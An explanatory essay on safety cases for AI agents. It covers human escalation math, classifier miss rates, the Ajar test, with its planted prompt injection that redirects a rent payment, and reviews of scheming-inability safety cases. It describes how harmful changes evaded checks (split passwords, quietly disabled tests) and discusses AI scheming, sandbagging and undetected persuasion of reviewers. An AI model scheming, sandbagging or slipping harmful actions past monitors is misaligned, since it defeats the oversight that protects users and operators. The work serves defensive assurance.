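Two of Anthropic's results for coding agents show how much *r* matters. Auto mode's classifier missed 17% of real overeager actions, so *e* would be 0.83 if it escalated every action it flagged. The paid testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, so *r* would be 0.136. Since 1 − 0.83 × 0.136 = 0.89, 89% of harmful actions would run. If the classifier denied the actions it flagged instead, 17% would run. The 89% is only an illustration, because the inputs come from different test sets with different kinds of harmful action.

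In Anthropic's study of the testers, both rates come from the same 1,053 commands. If the classifier had referred the commands it blocked to the testers instead, they would have approved 800. With the 116 that the classifier missed, 916 commands (87%) would have run, compared with 11% when the classifier denies what it flags. Real users might do better, because a check that asks only about suspicious commands would interrupt them much less often and could tell them what looked wrong.

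To meet its 20% target, the retailer needs *er* to be at least 0.8:

| Share of harmful refunds escalated (*e*) | Share of those that managers must refuse (*r*) |
|---|---|
| 83% | 96% |
| 90% | 89% |
| 95% | 84% |
| 100% | 80% |

Refunds that bypass the check make this harder. If only a share *c* of harmful refunds reaches the check, a fraction 1 − *cer* of them still goes through. With *c* at 95% and *e* and *r* both at 90%, that is 23%, so the safety case can fail even though all three rates look respectable.

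The target is easier to meet if the check denies the clear cases outright. If it denies a share *d* of harmful refunds and escalates a share *e*, and managers refuse a share *r* of those escalated, then a share 1 − *d* − *er* still runs. A check that denies 60% and escalates 30% would meet the target with managers who refuse only 70% of the harmful refunds they see, since 1 − 0.6 − 0.21 is 0.19. The retailer would probably find it easier to write better denial rules than to find managers who catch 96% of false claims.

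### What small tests can prove

The 17% miss rate comes from 9 misses in 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The retailer's 20% target falls inside that range, so a test of this size couldn't show whether the check meets it, even if the managers made no mistakes. Narrowing the range to about three percentage points either side would take around 600 harmful actions. These are hard to collect because, as Anthropic notes, an agent first has to attempt something dangerous in a real session.

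A check can pass every trial in a test and still have a failure rate above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so 3/*n* is the upper limit at 95% confidence. A tester therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to support a claim that fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmful actions get through. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) gives an upper limit of 3.84 in 10,000 for a test with no false alarms in 10,000 samples. This is higher than 3/*n* because the paper uses a different kind of interval.

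The upper limit on the attack success rate in the Trajectory Labs test depends on whether the runs were independent. The 720 failed attacks on Claude models in auto mode were 72 scenarios run ten times each. If every run were independent, the limit would be 3/720, or about 0.4%. If a scenario that failed once would fail every time, the nine repeats add no information, and the limit is 3/72, or about 4%. The truth is probably in between. A tester with a fixed budget should usually write more scenarios instead of repeating old ones, although a few repeats help show whether the check gives consistent verdicts.

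Both limits hold only if future attacks resemble the 72 scenarios, and a real attacker will look for an attack that doesn't.

### Testing the check without waiting for the agent

In the Trajectory Labs test, auto mode rarely had a harmful action to judge. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by giving a check actions that the agent never proposed.

In one banking task, a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent. The correct action changes scheduled payment 7 to 1,200. An instruction planted in the notice asks the agent to redirect payment 6 to an attacker. An ordinary test records a success if the agent ignores the instruction, whether or not the check would have allowed the redirection. Ajar submits both actions to the check at several points in the task, along with other actions the task doesn't need.

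It then calculates two scores, the share of required actions that the check allows and the share of unneeded actions that the check allows, weighted by harm. A reversible read counts 1, and an irreversible action that affects other people or moves money counts 27. A check that denies everything gets a perfect harm score but scores zero on the first measure, so neither score is informative alone.

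Sharma and colleagues tested five defences, including auto mode. Two had harm scores within 0.009 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1, but the agents' task completion rate was 37 percentage points higher with the slightly stricter one. A check can therefore be stricter without being less useful. The harm scores changed when the researchers asked the same questions again.

The retailer could do the same with last year's honest complaints. For each one, it would submit the correct refund and several wrong ones, such as double the amount or a payment to a stranger's card. Ajar covers only allow and deny, so the retailer would have to decide how to count a harmful refund that is escalated. It could reasonably count each one as 1 − *r* of an allowed refund, because a reviewer would let that fraction through.

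The person who wrote the rules shouldn't write all the tests. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, built a check on file changes by coding agents and tested it on 87 harmful changes. It missed seven, and after some repairs it missed none. Zabolotnii then had another company's model write new cases from the published policy, without access to the check or the earlier tests. Of the 62 new harmful changes that the check was designed to catch, it missed 16, or 26%. These included passwords split across several lines and settings that quietly switched off a project's tests.

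Harmless actions belong in the test too, because a check that blocks many out-of-bounds actions may block permitted ones almost as often. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, Claude Code's classifier blocked 46% of out-of-bounds actions and 37% of permitted ones. With so few actions, the difference could easily be chance, so the classifier may not have been distinguishing between the two groups at all.

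For tests of reviewers, *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) suggests planting ambiguous proposals as well as prohibited ones.

### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

The refund agent's safety case relies heavily on its managers, and people who build a system tend to take its reviewers for granted. Google DeepMind did so in a 2025 safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case concerns *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. Google DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm, and used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities.

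Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on this case and published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They praised Google DeepMind for publishing a clear argument and some of the reasons it might fail. They couldn't tell whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or meant it as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which it didn't meet.

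The reviewers objected that nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness measured much the same thing, whether the model notices that it has to change a configuration file to finish a task. They also objected that Google DeepMind could not rule out *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. They concluded that the results were moderate evidence that the model performs poorly on these tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacks the abilities in real use.

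Their objections to human oversight apply more directly to escalation. Google DeepMind assumed that its ordinary oversight, which had stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, would work as well on an AI system. The reviewers challenged this on several grounds:

- The case didn't specify who reviews what, who may approve, how fast they respond or how cases are escalated.
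- Ordinary oversight has failed without anyone hiding anything. In 2012 a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders in 45 minutes and lost more than 460 million dollars.
- AI systems work faster than people and can produce more than reviewers can read. Many copies of one model can also make the same mistake.
- In one of Google DeepMind's own tests, models swayed human decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection.
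- If AI systems help to write the monitors and logs, the oversight depends on what it is supposed to oversee.

This shows that saying "a human reviews it" adds little to a safety case. It doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro would have caused severe harm, and the reviewers didn't claim that it would. The retailer's safety case has to specify that a support manager decides, with the photographs in view, within a stated time and at no more than a stated number of cases a day. It also needs a measured catch rate.

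### A safety case for a coding agent

Some of the same reviewers tried to do better with their own example. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues invented RobotCorp, a company that makes robots that work alongside people. RobotCorp wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software.

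The top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than 10 million dollars, a death or more than one casualty, counted over the lifetime of the robots that run the agent's code. Half of that 1 in 10,000 limit is for harm involving human malice, a quarter is for mistakes and a quarter is for scheming.

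The draft's risk allowances don't yet add up. A scheming agent could do harm through the robots' code or by acting on the company's own systems, such as its finances. The draft assigns the entire allowance for scheming, 1 in 40,000, to the robot code, which leaves nothing for the company's systems. Barrett and colleagues also note that nobody has derived the 1 in 10,000 target, and they list this as an open defeater.

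RobotCorp could never demonstrate such a figure by experience, because it would need about 30,000 three-month periods without harm, or 7,500 years. It could instead combine several barriers. Four barriers that each fail one time in ten would all fail together one time in 10,000, and a tester can show a failure rate of one in ten with about 30 trials without a failure. But the combined figure holds only if the barriers fail independently. If one attack in 100 gets past all four for the same reason, the combined failure rate is at least one in 100, however well each barrier did in its own test.

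In Barrett and colleagues' draft, the two main barriers against harmful robot code are physical limits on the robots and oversight of the code. The draft also still includes Google DeepMind's argument that the model can't scheme, which Barrett and colleagues expect to remove. For oversight, they first adopted Google DeepMind's assumption that what works on employees works on AI, but withdrew it because no measurement could show it to be wrong. They now claim that oversight will stop at least a share *E* of the harmful changes that testers plant, at a false-alarm rate the developers can tolerate. The testers must assume an opponent that codes as well as the company's best reviewer, has read the whole review process and can spread an attack over many changes.

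Five controls support the new claim:

1. The system blocks any change that doesn't match an approved requirement.
2. Several verification tools examine the code on machines that the agent can't alter.
3. Another tool searches the agent's whole history for attacks spread over several changes.
4. Two people review each safety-relevant change, at first without the agent's explanation.
5. If the company confirms scheming, it suspends the agent and pulls its code from every build.

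This redesign removed four of the ten objections to oversight that the team had collected. For instance, it matters less that people can't read everything the agent writes, because the claim doesn't depend on a person outwitting the agent. The objection about timing was harder to answer, because suspending the agent does nothing about code already in customers' robots. The company would also have to audit the robots' software and perhaps recall some of them. If the model changes during the three months, the agent may only propose changes until it has passed the tests again.

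The claim about oversight is now testable, but nobody has tested it. *E* has not been given a value, and Barrett and colleagues mark the evidence for all five controls "to be gathered". They also leave open whether the controls might share a weakness. RobotCorp therefore considered whether to pay for the controls and the tests instead of whether to deploy the agent. That was the right choice on this evidence, and the retailer should be equally willing to make a smaller decision than it first planned.

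One of the planned tests would suit the retailer well. It compares reviewers who see the agent's explanation with reviewers who don't, and records how many faults each group catches as the number of cases grows.

### Tying the agent's authority to current evidence

A sound safety case can become wrong within weeks. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) observes that traditional cases rely on a fairly stable product, stable evidence and changes that people manage, and that autonomous AI systems make all three harder to assume. It recommends keeping track of the events that would invalidate an agent's safety case.

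Zabolotnii turns this into a *runtime assurance contract*, which makes an agent's authority depend on evidence that is current when the agent acts. The contract first classifies an action as allow, require review or deny. The action then runs only if every mandatory condition holds: the facts are fresh, the record is complete, the component is approved for the task, and no earlier failure is unresolved. If the action needs review, a qualified person must be able to answer before the deadline. The contract treats an unknown result as a failure. If no reviewer is available, it delays or stops the action and never approves it automatically.

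An alternative is to add the warning signs into one risk score, so that good results in one area offset bad ones in another. Zabolotnii compared such a score with the check on the 87 harmful file changes. The score used weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and a threshold of 0.6, all from a software vendor's published example, so no single warning was enough to stop a change. It allowed 56 of the 63 changes that should have been blocked and all 24 that should have been sent for review.

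Lowering the threshold to 0.25 made the score behave exactly like the contract. Zabolotnii proves that, for yes-or-no warnings, the two agree on every case only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, so that any one warning is enough. This result is a reason not to let warnings cancel out, which a score with a low enough threshold also prevents. Neither method can react to a problem that its detectors don't find, and both missed the same 16 changes in the independently written test.

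Each approval under the contract applies to particular versions of the facts, the rules and the action. The full contract gave the intended result in all 18 short invented histories. A version that accepted approvals after the facts or rules had changed got 13 right, and one that assumed a reviewer was always available got 16. These results confirm only that the program follows its design. In a further test of 72 proposed actions, a separately written program with the same features did just as well as the contract, so the benefit comes from the features, which a company could build into its existing software.

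For the refund agent, the conditions could come straight from the safety case:

| Evidence that must be current | What happens if it fails or is missing |
|---|---|
| The running model and policy are the versions the retailer tested | The agent only proposes refunds, and a manager decides each one |
| Managers refused at least 80% of planted claims in the past 20 working days | The check holds large refunds for a different, tested reviewer |
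| The queue is short enough for managers to meet their deadlines | The agent takes on no new complaints |
| Last night's comparison with the payment company's statement found no unexplained payment | The agent stops paying until someone has explained it |

These responses can conflict. If the retailer updates the model, every refund goes to the managers, which may lengthen their queue and lower their catch rate. The retailer should therefore test a new model while the old one is still running. As Zabolotnii acknowledges, a system that halts whenever evidence is missing can also delay care or deny people a service.

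### Whether escalation counts as a safety barrier

Safety engineers give a barrier credit for preventing harm that would otherwise have happened, so the credit an escalation deserves depends on what the check would have done without it. Escalating actions that the check would have allowed stops a share *r* of the harmful ones, while escalating actions that it would have denied lets the remaining 1 − *r* through. A safety case that adds a human reviewer to a check that used to deny is therefore weaker on harm, even though it lists one more safeguard. The company may still prefer to escalate for the sake of honest customers, but that benefit is separate from preventing harm.

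A harmful refund that the check allows never reaches a manager, so the manager's review can't serve as a backup for the check, and both have to work. To catch some of the check's misses, the retailer has to send managers a random sample of the refunds that the check would have allowed.

One reason to count human review in the safety argument is that some risks remain after every technical measure. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives this as the reason regulations such as Article 14 of the EU AI Act require human oversight, but adds that oversight can easily fail. A manager reviewing a refund can phone the customer, which no rule can do. Holding the action until someone reviews it also helps by itself, because if the default is to deny, a harmful refund that nobody reviews doesn't run. Without a hold, the manager is asked about an irreversible action only after it has run, which *From Language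 Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls "notification rather than control".

The objection to counting human review as a safeguard is that companies often do so without measuring whether it works. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is formally present but cannot in practice judge independently. Its remedies include a minimum review time for safety-critical decisions and access to the original evidence.

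Failures shared by the check and the reviewer are harder to fix than inattention. Suppose a thief takes over the account of a customer with a ten-year history of honest orders and requests a refund. The check rates the refund as low risk because of that history. If another rule escalates the refund because of its size, the manager reads the same history and is reassured. The check and the manager may each do well in separate tests and still both miss this fraud. The same can happen if the check and the reviewer are language models trained on much the same data.

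This affects how the retailer should measure *r*. If the check already denies obvious fraud, managers see only the harder cases, so a catch rate based on planted claims of every kind will be too high. The retailer should plant claims that pass the denial rules and trigger an escalation, and report the results separately for each kind of fraud. If managers catch 90% of faked photographs and 10% of stolen accounts, an average describes neither, and fraudsters will move toward stolen accounts. For stolen accounts, calling the phone number the customer gave years ago would help more than having a second manager review the same file, because the call adds information that the thief doesn't control.

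The retailer can also calculate how much it would lose if its managers caught nothing. The check denies 60% of harmful refunds outright, so if *r* is zero, the other 40% go through, a loss of $40,000 over the three months. If the retailer could survive that loss, it can run the agent while it collects better evidence about its managers. Otherwise, it should cap the total that the agent may pay, including refunds that managers approve, and let no manager override the cap.
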